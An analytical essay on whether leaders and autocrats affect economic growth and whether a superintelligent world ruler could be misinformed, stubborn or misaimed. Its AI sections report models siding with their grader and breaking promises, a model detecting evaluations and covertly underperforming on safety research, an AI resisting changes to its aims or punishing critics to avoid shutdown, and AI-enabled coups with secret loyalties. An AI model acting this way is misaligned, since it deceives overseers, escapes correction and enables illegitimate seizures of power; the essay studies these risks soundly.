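Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. They used these deaths because, when a leader leaves office for other reasons, a bad economy may have brought the leader down, and a change in growth can't then be credited to the change of leader.

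If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times. In fact, the variance of the changes was 31 percent higher. Jones and Olken converted this into an estimate of how much leaders matter, θ:

θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

Here J, the variance of the changes relative to normal, is 1.31. T, the number of years on each side of the death, is 5, and σ, the usual variation in annual growth, is about 6 percentage points. This makes θ about 1.5, so replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six leaders would raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

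The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and Jones and Olken could detect no effect for democratic leaders. Autocrats mattered most where no legislature or political party restrained them. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after his death.

These results fit the prediction of a wider spread. Growth fell by only 0.1 points on average when a leader died. That does not mean autocracy is harmless, since another autocrat often succeeds one who dies.

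It is much harder to say which leaders were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. A rough calculation shows why. If growth varies by 6 points from year to year, luck can easily move a ten-year average by 6/√10 ≈ 1.9 points. That is more than the benefit of a considerably better leader, so some celebrated autocrats were probably just lucky.

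### One-man rule and party rule

In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) distinguish personalist autocracies, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, in which a party, army or legislature restrains the leader. In 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, economic growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

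Growing one percentage point faster a year would leave a country 64 percent richer after fifty years. But personalist rulers might have taken over countries that were already in trouble, so Blattman and colleagues also compared each country with its own past, allowing for its recent growth and for worldwide changes. Autocracy reduced income under five of eight ways of classifying countries. When the researchers separated personalist regimes from other autocracies, any clear loss was confined to the personalist ones. These regimes also tended to have less private investment, worse public services or more conflict.

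The evidence for a personalist penalty is suggestive, but only two of the six measures of personal rule showed it clearly in the main analysis. The measures often disagree, and some classify Mao's government as institutionalised. *The Political U* (Campos, 2026) proposes a different pattern, in which countries that mix democracy and autocracy do worse than democracies or autocracies. The evidence for this includes simple comparisons that cannot establish cause.

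Some of the variation in autocracies' growth may also be measurement error. Iasmin Goes found that between 2005 and 2020 the World Bank published four different figures for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 2000, ranging from 1.47 to 18.2 percent. Countries with weak statistical offices will seem to have more erratic economies than they do.

### Checking official growth from space

Autocrats can also exaggerate growth, as Chinese officials exaggerated harvests. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with satellite measurements of light at night. This light generally increases as an economy grows, and it is hard for a government to fake.

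Suppose democracies typically report economic growth of 3 percent when their lights grow by 10 percent. If an autocracy reports 4 percent for the same increase in light, the difference may be exaggeration. Martinez used data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 and estimated that autocracies overstated annual growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, a government would report true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

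This method assumes that the type of government does not affect the link between light and output in some other way. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, show that the link differs between cities and the countryside, between periods and between satellites. The satellites usually pass over well after midnight and mainly detect newly lit areas. In the United States, lights have dimmed while the economy has grown.

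Martinez's estimate held after allowing for many differences between countries, including their level of development. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), also reports that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as during low growth and before elections. An accidental difference in lighting would not obviously follow that pattern. The direction of the result is therefore fairly convincing, but the exact figure of 35 percent is less so.

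Elected governments exaggerate their growth too. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used night lights to study democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1 percent preceded a 0.5 percent rise in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

If Martinez is right, comparisons based on official figures are biased in favour of autocracies. Dividing the averages in Blattman and colleagues by 1.35 would lower growth in institutionalised autocracies from 2.31 to 1.7 percent, and in personalist ones from 1.37 to 1.0 percent. Democracies, which nearly tie with institutionalised autocracies before the adjustment, would then lead them by 0.7 points. The adjustment is rough, because the two studies cover different years and autocracies may not all exaggerate at the same rate.

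Even accurate growth figures would miss much of the damage in the Soviet and Chinese cases. Uzbek cotton counted as output, but the loss of the Aral Sea was not subtracted.

### What concentrated power can achieve

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and from 1968 to 1981 his party held every seat in parliament. In 1966 his government gave itself broad powers to force landowners to sell, often well below the market price, so they could not delay new housing for years. By 1990 more than four in five Singaporeans lived in state-built flats. Annual income per person rose from about $500 in 1965 to about $12,000 in 1990, without adjusting for inflation.

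A government with few opponents can act quickly and coordinate large projects, and it may plan further ahead if it expects to stay in power. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci, 2024) describes the argument that an autocrat with a large personal stake in the country's future may invest more than an elected leader would. But an autocrat who fears a coup has reason to take what he can now. Jones and Olken found that how long a leader had ruled did not predict whether growth would rise or fall after his death.

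Lee's government made mistakes as well. It urged families to stop at two children, and did not reverse the policy until 1987, about a decade after the birth rate had fallen too low to keep the population steady. Births have also fallen in many countries without such a policy, so the campaign may not have made much difference.

Singapore is good evidence that a dominant party can govern well, but weaker evidence that a ruler nobody can correct would, because foreign companies could have taken their money elsewhere if Lee had governed badly. Blattman and colleagues also count Singapore among the institutionalised autocracies, along with China and Thailand during their decades of rapid growth.

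The evidence best supports the view that unchecked rule makes results vary more. Weaker evidence suggests that one-man rule also lowers average growth. Nobody has shown that unchecked rulers make more mistakes per decision, since that would require counting all their decisions, including the ones that went well. Democracies had deadly famines almost as often as other countries, but fewer people died where political rights were greater, which suggests that unchecked rulers make larger errors.

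A wide spread is more dangerous when there is only one government. Suppose the world has 100 equally populous countries, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous ruler. About ten countries will be badly governed at any time, and the chance of more than twenty is below one in a thousand. If a single ruler governed everyone and the chance of disaster was the same, the average number of victims would be the same. But there would be a one in ten chance that the whole world was badly governed, with no other country to help.

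## Whether a superintelligent ruler could be misinformed or refuse to change course

A world with one ruler would be safer if that ruler were much less likely than Mao or Stalin to make a disastrous mistake. A superintelligence could read every report on the day it arrived, and it would not need local officials to count the grain. But only some of the causes of the earlier disasters depended on human limits, and others could affect any ruler that has to learn about the world from evidence.

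Nobody can test a superintelligence yet. Experiments on today's language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can show that a failing does not require a human brain, though not that a much more capable system would share it.

### Measuring the harvest directly

Delay in getting and acting on information is the problem an AI ruler would be most likely to solve. Chinese planners usually based grain quotas on harvests from at least two years earlier. An AI ruler could estimate yields from satellite images and soil sensors while the crop was still growing, and change a quota the same day. It would know where to send grain, though moving it would still take time.

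Direct measurement would also prevent most of the harm from false reports. The village that harvests 100 tonnes and needs 80 has to sell the state 85 percent of its surplus. When officials reported a harvest of 201 tonnes, the state's share came to 103 tonnes. If instruments overestimated the harvest by 5 percent, the state would take about 21 tonnes, leaving the village about one tonne short of what it needs.

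People would still have reasons to hide information from a superintelligent ruler. Chinese villages hid grain when the state took everything above an allowance, and satellites cannot detect grain in a cellar. If a sensor determined how much grain a farmer could keep, the farmer would gain by tampering with it. The ruler could search every house, as Chinese officials did, or take less grain so that people had less reason to hide it. Opinions are harder to measure than grain, because citizens who feared the ruler would probably say in surveys that they were content, and field sensors could not correct those answers.

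### Subordinates that please their grader

A superintelligence might govern through copies of itself. A copy would have no career to protect, and if it shared the ruler's goals, it would want the ruler to know the truth. Such a copy would not have the fear that silenced Chinese officials. But the ruler might also train cheaper, specialised AIs for routine work, and those could learn to please whoever scores them.

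Developers train many AI systems partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a system's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The system may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

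Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

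| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader against users or developers more often as training went on. The results may overstate the problem in released products, which normally go through safety training, but they show that an AI with no job to lose can still learn to tailor its behaviour to its grader.

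In Prendergast's model of yes-men, subordinates benefit from flattering the boss because the boss never learns the true answer. An AI ruler that measured some harvests itself could score its subordinates on accuracy, so they would please it by reporting honestly. But they would still have reason to flatter it on questions it could not check, which are also where it most needs their reports.

Mao made matters worse by telling everyone what he hoped to hear. A much gentler hint can mislead some language models. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. In some trials the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. This lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 15 to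 34 points in four others. Three Anthropic models showed no detectable loss.

The two OpenAI models went wrong mainly because they found less of the evidence against the suggested answer. Luna, for example, often put the suggested name into its searches. Telling models to look for contrary evidence raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by about 10. A ruler could avoid the problem more simply by not sharing its guesses.

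Inspections may not catch a subordinate that knows it is being inspected. Local officials in China staged what touring leaders saw. The AI news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell when it was being evaluated, and that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, thought this made its own tests less useful. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

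A superintelligence might be able to read the internal workings of its AI subordinates far better than people can, and so detect false reports without having to trust the subordinates' answers. This is probably the best reason to expect such reports to disappear. It would not help the ruler detect false reports from its human subjects, unless it could read their minds too.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

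Even honest subordinates might be unable to tell a ruler everything it needs to know. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" that central planning has a deeper problem than inefficiency, because no single mind ever has all the knowledge it would need. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) restates the argument, this knowledge is scattered among many people and tied to their particular situations, and it often changes too quickly for a central authority to collect and use.

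Hayek thought prices solve much of the problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, although most of them have never heard of the mine.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had already proposed in the 1930s that planners could imitate this process by trial and error. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes his idea as a kind of algorithm, in which the planning board raises the official price of anything in short supply and lowers it when there is a surplus. In its simplest form:

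new price = old price + k × (quantity demanded − quantity supplied)

Here k sets how strongly the board reacts. If k is 0.1 and bread costs 10 roubles, a 20-tonne shortage leads the board to raise the price to 12 roubles. A human board could make such adjustments for a few hundred goods, perhaps once a month, while an AI could make them for millions of goods every minute.

Limited computing power is therefore no longer the main objection to economic planning. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, reports that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. But it grants that the argument about knowledge is still valid, because a planner with unlimited computing power might not know what to compute.

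Hayek's argument also has some mathematical support. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) compares systems in which everybody sends a planner one message with systems in which people exchange messages over several rounds. In some situations, the systems with several rounds need exponentially less communication.

For example, a household choosing among 30 goods has 2³⁰ possible combinations, so a complete report of its preferences could require about a billion numbers. If it can see the prices, it only has to name the one basket it wants. This result favours interaction in general, though, and a market is only one form of it. Lange's board also learns in rounds, and a superintelligence could talk to every household at once.

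Whether AI could overcome Hayek's objection to central planning depends on what kind of knowledge the planner lacks. Some of it, such as rainfall, grain stocks and the position of every lorry, already exists as data or could be measured with instruments, and a superintelligence could collect it easily.

Practical skill is harder to collect because people often can't put it into words. A mechanic may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to explain how they can tell. But an AI could learn to do this from recordings of engines that later broke down, much as language models learned grammatical rules that few speakers can state. Such skill is probably a weaker barrier to planning than it was in 1945.

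The hardest cases are preferences that people discover only by choosing. Passengers who are asked whether they would take a later bus for half the fare may answer honestly and be wrong, because they have never waited for that bus in the rain. No record of the answer exists until they face the choice. The same is true of demand for a product that nobody has invented.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which is about regulating AI, sides with Hayek, arguing that gathering more data does not solve the problem because the most useful knowledge is unspoken and depends on its context. The argument is convincing for untried choices but less so for skills, which machines can increasingly learn by watching.

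Current research does not settle the dispute. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares central and decentralised planning in a simulation, but acknowledges that the two do not yet face the same discovery problem. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) points out that Hayek and his ally Ludwig von Mises wrote about human planners, and it leaves an all-knowing planner outside its theory. A superintelligence would fall between human planners and an all-knowing one, because it would know far more than any ministry but would still have to find things out.

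An AI ruler could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping markets. China had no grain price that would have shown shortages because it had banned private trade, not because Mao lacked intelligence. Markets would not be enough, since prices do not reflect the hunger of people with no money. The ruler would also need to let people complain and refuse, and to pay attention when they did.

### The same wrong answer every time

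A superintelligence could still have odd weaknesses, since it only has to beat people at nearly all intellectual work. Today's models have them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into sets of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each to pass a set, those five passed an average of only 86 percent of the sets.

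Some drop is inevitable when one error in sixteen answers fails the whole set. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have passed about 70 percent of the sets:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

It actually passed 92.4 percent, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It failed 2.2 percent of single tries and had a 2.1 percent chance of failing the same question four times in a row, so asking it again would have corrected almost none of its errors.

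If a ruler checked its decisions by consulting copies of itself, the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, a second judge reduces errors only if the two judges err independently. AI models from different companies may not be independent enough either. In one set of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they rarely failed the other three.

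The exam does not show that AI is less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered the original question in each set correctly 90.8 percent of the time, but nobody tested whether they would give the same answer if asked sixteen times. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the results have less to do with reasoning.

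The results don't show a permanent limit either. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.4 percent of the sets and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4 percent, so a much stronger system might pass all of them. But the exam does show that a system capable of advanced mathematics isn't necessarily dependable on simple things. With a superintelligent ruler, the worrying case would be a rare error that every copy makes and applies in every district.

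People could help to catch such errors, because the questions they find hard differ from those AI models do. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 types of question and found a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects, which people found easy. The contrast is partly due to the questions having been chosen to trip up models. Still, it suggests that outsiders much less intelligent than the ruler could be useful as a check, provided the ruler had to listen to them.

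### Sticking with a failing plan

Even a ruler that noticed its mistake might not change course. Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's investment exercise to o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the model had made the first choice, they also told it that its job depended on good judgement. The table shows how much of the second sum, $20 million, the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

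| Who made the first choice, and the result | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The same decision-maker, bad result | About $13 million | $4.7 million |
| The same decision-maker, good result | $8 to 9.5 million | $14.4 million |
| Somebody else, bad result | $8 to 9.5 million | $5.2 million |
| Somebody else, good result | $8 to 9.5 million | $14.2 million |

The model moved money away from failures, and moved slightly more when the failure was its own. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) also found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. In comparable studies, people were about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a project if they had already invested in it.

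Barkett and colleagues did get o4-mini to favour a failing division in another experiment. They told it to play an executive who had championed the division for more than twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. On average, the model gave the division 69 percent of the money. But the experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, and an executive whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it. They also report that pairs of models deciding as equals stuck with the failing division 99 percent of the time, but this result is unreliable because the published averages for that experiment contradict each other.

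Other models persist too long without any such story. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game in which players fill nets with crab, octopus or fish. Switching to a different animal empties the net, but the offers change, so switching is often worthwhile. The researchers estimated how much better the alternative had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay, which would be 0 for an ideal player.

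People scored 3.2 on average, compared with 2.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 filled about 5 percent fewer nets than people did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, made the opposite mistake by switching too early. The models showed no common tendency, and all of them are now at least a year old.

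Xiao and Yu tested newer models on a task closer to real work. They gave each model a question and a record of ten earlier searches, which either followed a false trail or went through irrelevant documents. Eight of the nine models almost always found a productive approach after irrelevant searches, but eight of the nine were less likely to find one after a false trail. The success rate fell by 4 to 17 percentage points for seven of them, and from 87 percent to 23.5 percent for the eighth, Qwen3-Next, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

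Whether the record described the work as the model's own or somebody else's made no detectable difference. The false trail in the record itself seems to have misled the models. Self-justification does not explain the result, because a model has nothing to justify in another's mistake. If the record was what misled them, replacing the decision-maker would not help unless the replacement also started without the old record.

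In some other experiments, it did matter whether the answer was the model's own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider. It changed 13.1 percent of its answers when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when the researchers hid it. The difference vanished when they said the visible answer came from another model. But the models in the study also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

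A ruler also has to judge whether its own policy is working. Much of the evidence from earlier studies that language models favour their own answers when acting as judges is weaker than it looked. A model may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges chose the replacement nearly as often. On average, uncertainty about the right answer explained about 90 percent of the apparent self-preference. Once this was accounted for, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

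Labels can bring the bias back. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. Without labels, the models showed no reliable preference for their own choices after adjustment for quality and for how harshly each judge marked. The researchers then labelled some selections "your own selection" and others as another model's, whether or not this was true. Judges scored the same work 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own. With research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

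An AI ruler might reduce these biases by having a copy of itself review a policy's results without knowing who chose the policy, or without having seen the earlier work. No human ruler has had this option; Mao, for example, could not assess the Great Leap Forward without knowing that it was his own policy. But the AI would have to choose to run the review and act on it, since nobody else could force it to.

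The explanation that best fits Mao's behaviour at Lushan is that he was defending his authority, and none of these experiments tests it. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would have less to fear from admitting a mistake. But if it still depended on people's cooperation, or thought that an admission would encourage them to shut it down or alter it, it might have the same reason as Mao to punish a critic.

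### Effects nobody has observed

The sparrow campaign would have been risky even for a ruler that read every report and had no pride at stake, because nobody had measured how fast crop pests would multiply without the birds.

More intelligence helps a ruler draw better conclusions from the evidence it has, but it cannot create missing observations. Suppose a planner is choosing between two theories, that pests will stay under control without sparrows and that they will multiply. After each new piece of evidence, the planner should update the odds like this:

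new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the first theory is true ÷ chance if the second is true)

If all the recorded evidence is equally likely under both theories, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the evidence does not change the odds between them, however intelligent the planner is.

Even a fairly good measurement may leave too much uncertainty. In the simple model of pests and predators, killing a fifth of the predators lets the pests grow at a rate of 0.2r, where r is how fast the pests breed. If the planner knows only that r is between 0.8 and 1.2 per month, and people keep the predators at that lower level, the pest population after a year could be anywhere from 7 to 18 times its starting size. A faster computer would not narrow that range.

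The value of a trial follows from the same uncertainty. Suppose the planner thinks there is an 80 percent chance that killing sparrows will save 4 million tonnes of grain a year, and a 20 percent chance that it will cost 9 million. These are roughly the amounts that the Academy's estimate and the later research imply. Killing the sparrows everywhere at once has an expected gain of:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 9 = 1.4 million tonnes a year

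The planner might reasonably go ahead. But if the planner ran a reliable trial first and dropped the policy when the trial failed, the expected gain would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 million tonnes a year. Waiting two years for the result would mean forgoing 2.8 million tonnes, which the better decision would make up in less than two more years. The trial would also avoid the one in five chance of a national disaster.

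A superintelligence would probably need fewer trials than Mao did. It could test a few fields under netting before risking a county. It might also have a better sense of what it did not know, which would make it more likely to run a trial.

A superintelligence's success in other fields could still mislead people about whether it could be misinformed. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has helped produce formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Everything a mathematical proof needs follows from definitions and axioms, but someone has to observe locusts in Henan to learn how fast they breed.

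AI developers have run into the same limit with their own products. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This worked because few people were using the model and the company could switch it off.

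Some policies cannot be tested on a small scale. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would affect every country, and a trial weak enough to be harmless might not reveal the harm the full policy would do. Where a local trial is possible, a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign countries to compare with its own. It could still compare regions, but only if it let some of them refuse the policy.

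## Whether a superintelligent ruler could have wrong aims and nobody to correct it

Trying a policy in a few counties first protects people only if the ruler cares when the trial goes badly. A ruler that wanted the land more than it wanted the people living there could see the bad results and continue anyway. The fault would lie in the ruler's aims, and a more intelligent ruler with those aims could do more harm.

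The ministry that is rewarded only for cotton has four canals, which cost the country a net 12 million roubles a year. A cleverer ministry might find a route for a fifth canal that its engineers had thought impossible. If that canal added 10 million roubles of cotton a year and cost people downstream 50 million, the annual loss would rise to 52 million. A government that counted both the cotton and the downstream losses would refuse the fifth canal, and might use the same cleverness to stop the existing four from leaking.

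Rulers' ignorance also sometimes protected their people. Chinese villages hid grain, and provincial officials fed peasants from local stores without telling Beijing. A ruler that could find every sack would also have known how little grain there was. Depending on its aims, it might have stopped collecting grain or taken all that was left.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence would not by itself give a ruler good aims. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which an agent can use for any purpose. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island.

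One objection is that some moral claims may be true whatever anyone thinks of them. A mind that can prove difficult theorems might then discover that it is wrong to let people starve, and act accordingly. Bostrom's first answer comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire might override the moral belief, or a very intelligent system might never form that belief.

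Another objection is that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom replies that this man could still be brilliant at planning, whether or not he is irrational.

That reply works partly because of how Bostrom defines intelligence. Critics can say that anyone who fully understood pain would see a reason to avoid it on Tuesdays too, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to miss this. Whether moral insight comes with skill at planning is still an open question, so it would be rash to hand over power on the assumption that it does. The Soviet planners who predicted that the Aral Sea would shrink still chose to let it happen.

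The thesis is about which minds are possible, though, not which ones developers are likely to build. An AI that learns from human writing, under developers who want it to be helpful, may well have fairly human aims. But developers don't always get the aims they intend. During training, for example, OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader.

An AI with a bad aim would also have a reason to keep it. Suppose a ruler wants only cotton and expects to grow 100 million tonnes. If people altered it to care about the sea as well, it would grow 60 million. The ruler would judge the change by its present aim and see a loss of 40 million tonnes, even if everybody else thought the result was much better. Bostrom expects agents with many different final goals to resist such changes for this reason. The ruler could learn from protests that people objected, but this would not give it a reason to agree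 with them.

### An AI with good aims and an AI with bad ones

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. The explanation depends on whether the ruler is an AI with good aims, an AI with bad aims, or a human who commands obedient AI.

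| Cause of past disasters | AI with good aims | AI with bad aims | Human commanding obedient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or false figures | Mostly gone | Mostly gone | Mostly gone, if the human wants the truth |
| Effects nobody has observed | Remain, but trials would limit the harm | Remain, and harm to people may not matter to it | Remain |
| Wilful ignorance | Unlikely | Unlikely, since the truth helps it | Remains |
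| Punishing critics | Unlikely | Likely if they can obstruct it | Remains, and becomes easier |
| Accepting known harm | Rare, but possible in hard trade-offs | Remains, and becomes more effective | Depends on the human |

An AI with good aims would probably have cut China's grain quotas in 1959 and sent far more food to Ukraine in 1933. It could still make mistakes about things it could not observe. Its aims might also be good for some people and not others. If its developers built it to look after one country's citizens, it might treat everybody else much as the British authorities treated starving villagers in Bengal.

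An AI with bad aims could harm people without hating them. Stalin and Mao needed peasants to grow the next crop, and hungry peasants grew less, so even a callous ruler had a selfish reason to keep enough of them fit to work. If machines did the farming, an AI with other uses for the land would lose nothing when people starved.

Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a superintelligent ruler accepted a harm or could not avoid it. Historians learned something about Mao from his reaction to the Xinyang report, but a ruler that already knew everything in such a report would have no reason to react to it. If it let avoidable harm continue, that would be strong evidence that it accepted the harm. But people would first have to know that the harm was avoidable, and the ruler would usually be a much better judge of that than they were.

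### A human ruler with obedient AI

Even dictators depend on other people to fight, run ministries and produce food, and those people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could end this dependence once it surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. Leaders could then replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone.

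They estimate how large such a workforce might be. By 2030, the largest AI company could have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, the company could run:

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies, up to 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

Even a million copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as nearly five million people.

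A leader might demand loyal systems openly. In one of the study's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which to obey if the two conflict. The head of an AI company might instead build a secret loyalty into its AI and have each generation pass it on to the next. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan how to seize power.

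Even Stalin and Mao depended on people who could refuse their orders, and local officials sometimes objected. At Lushan in 1959, Mao threatened to raise another army if the existing one would not follow him. A ruler with enough obedient robots would not need to make that threat.

The human ruler would still have human weaknesses. He could order his AI to leave out bad news, or he could punish the people it identified as critics. Davidson and colleagues add that he could eventually replace his closest allies, and that strikes would achieve little if machines did the strikers' work.

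Nobody has yet seized power this way, so the argument rests on what the technology would make possible. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that AI could make a state more capable but its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. The engineers who run the data centres might then be able to refuse orders, as generals can now, but this would protect people only while the ruler still needed those engineers. The AI might also disobey. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a coup could succeed with the help of AI that hid its real aims and later took power for itself.

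### Better information without elections

Sen argued that democracy prevents famine by supplying information and giving leaders a reason to act on it. AI could supply much of that information instead. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) says that the Soviet Union struggled to process enough information to plan well, and that AI could remove this weakness of autocracies.

The same technology could give rulers less reason to act. In von Knebel's account, rulers widened the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers, taxes and educated workers. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. Rulers with automated armies and workplaces would have less need to make such concessions. Von Knebel acknowledges that citizens might also get autonomous weapons and so become harder to ignore, and that modern democracy is too young to provide much data.

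A simple rule separates a ruler's need for support from its concern for the victims. Suppose it sends famine relief if:

w × d + g > k

Here d is the extra support it would lose by doing nothing, and w is how much it values each point of support. g is how much it cares about the victims themselves, and k is how much relief would set back its other goals.

In the earlier example of a famine that affected 10 percent of voters, the government lost 3.5 percentage points more support by doing nothing than by sending relief, so d is 3.5. If w is 2 and k is 5, an elected government will send relief even if it doesn't care about the victims, because wd is 7, which is more than k. For a ruler that nobody can remove, w may be zero, in which case it will send relief only if g is more than 5.

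A ruler with good aims would meet that condition. For any other ruler, measuring hunger more accurately would not raise g, and I can't see what else would replace the pressure of an election.

Elections could also continue without having this effect. According to Qureshi's summary, Rose Hadshar, who worked on the study of AI-enabled coups, thinks a small group with powerful AI might no longer have to respond to elections, laws or the threat of strikes, even if these still existed formally.

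### What ended the earlier errors

Outsiders or rivals helped to end, expose or limit several of the historical disasters. A single ruler of the whole world would have far fewer outsiders and rivals.

| What helped | Example | AI ruling the world | Human ruling the world through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | China moved away from mass campaigns after Mao died | Absent | Present, unless AI carries on the ruler's aims |
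| Rivals in the party | Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 | Absent, unless copies of the AI disagree | Weak or absent |
| Foreign grain | The Soviet Union imported grain after the 1963 harvest | Absent | Absent |
| Detection abroad | Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl | Absent | Absent |
| A change of mind | Mao retreated after the Xinyang report | Depends on its aims | Possible |

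Death is a slow and unreliable check on a ruler's mistakes. Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin died because Khrushchev supported him too. But death does limit how long one person can persist in a mistake. If a bad ruler has a 4 percent chance each year of dying or losing office, he has an even chance of being gone within 17 years. An AI that does not age and has no rivals could continue as long as its machines worked. Davidson and colleagues think a human ruler's aims could last as long if he left AI systems behind to pursue them. If he controlled only one country, other states might still intervene.

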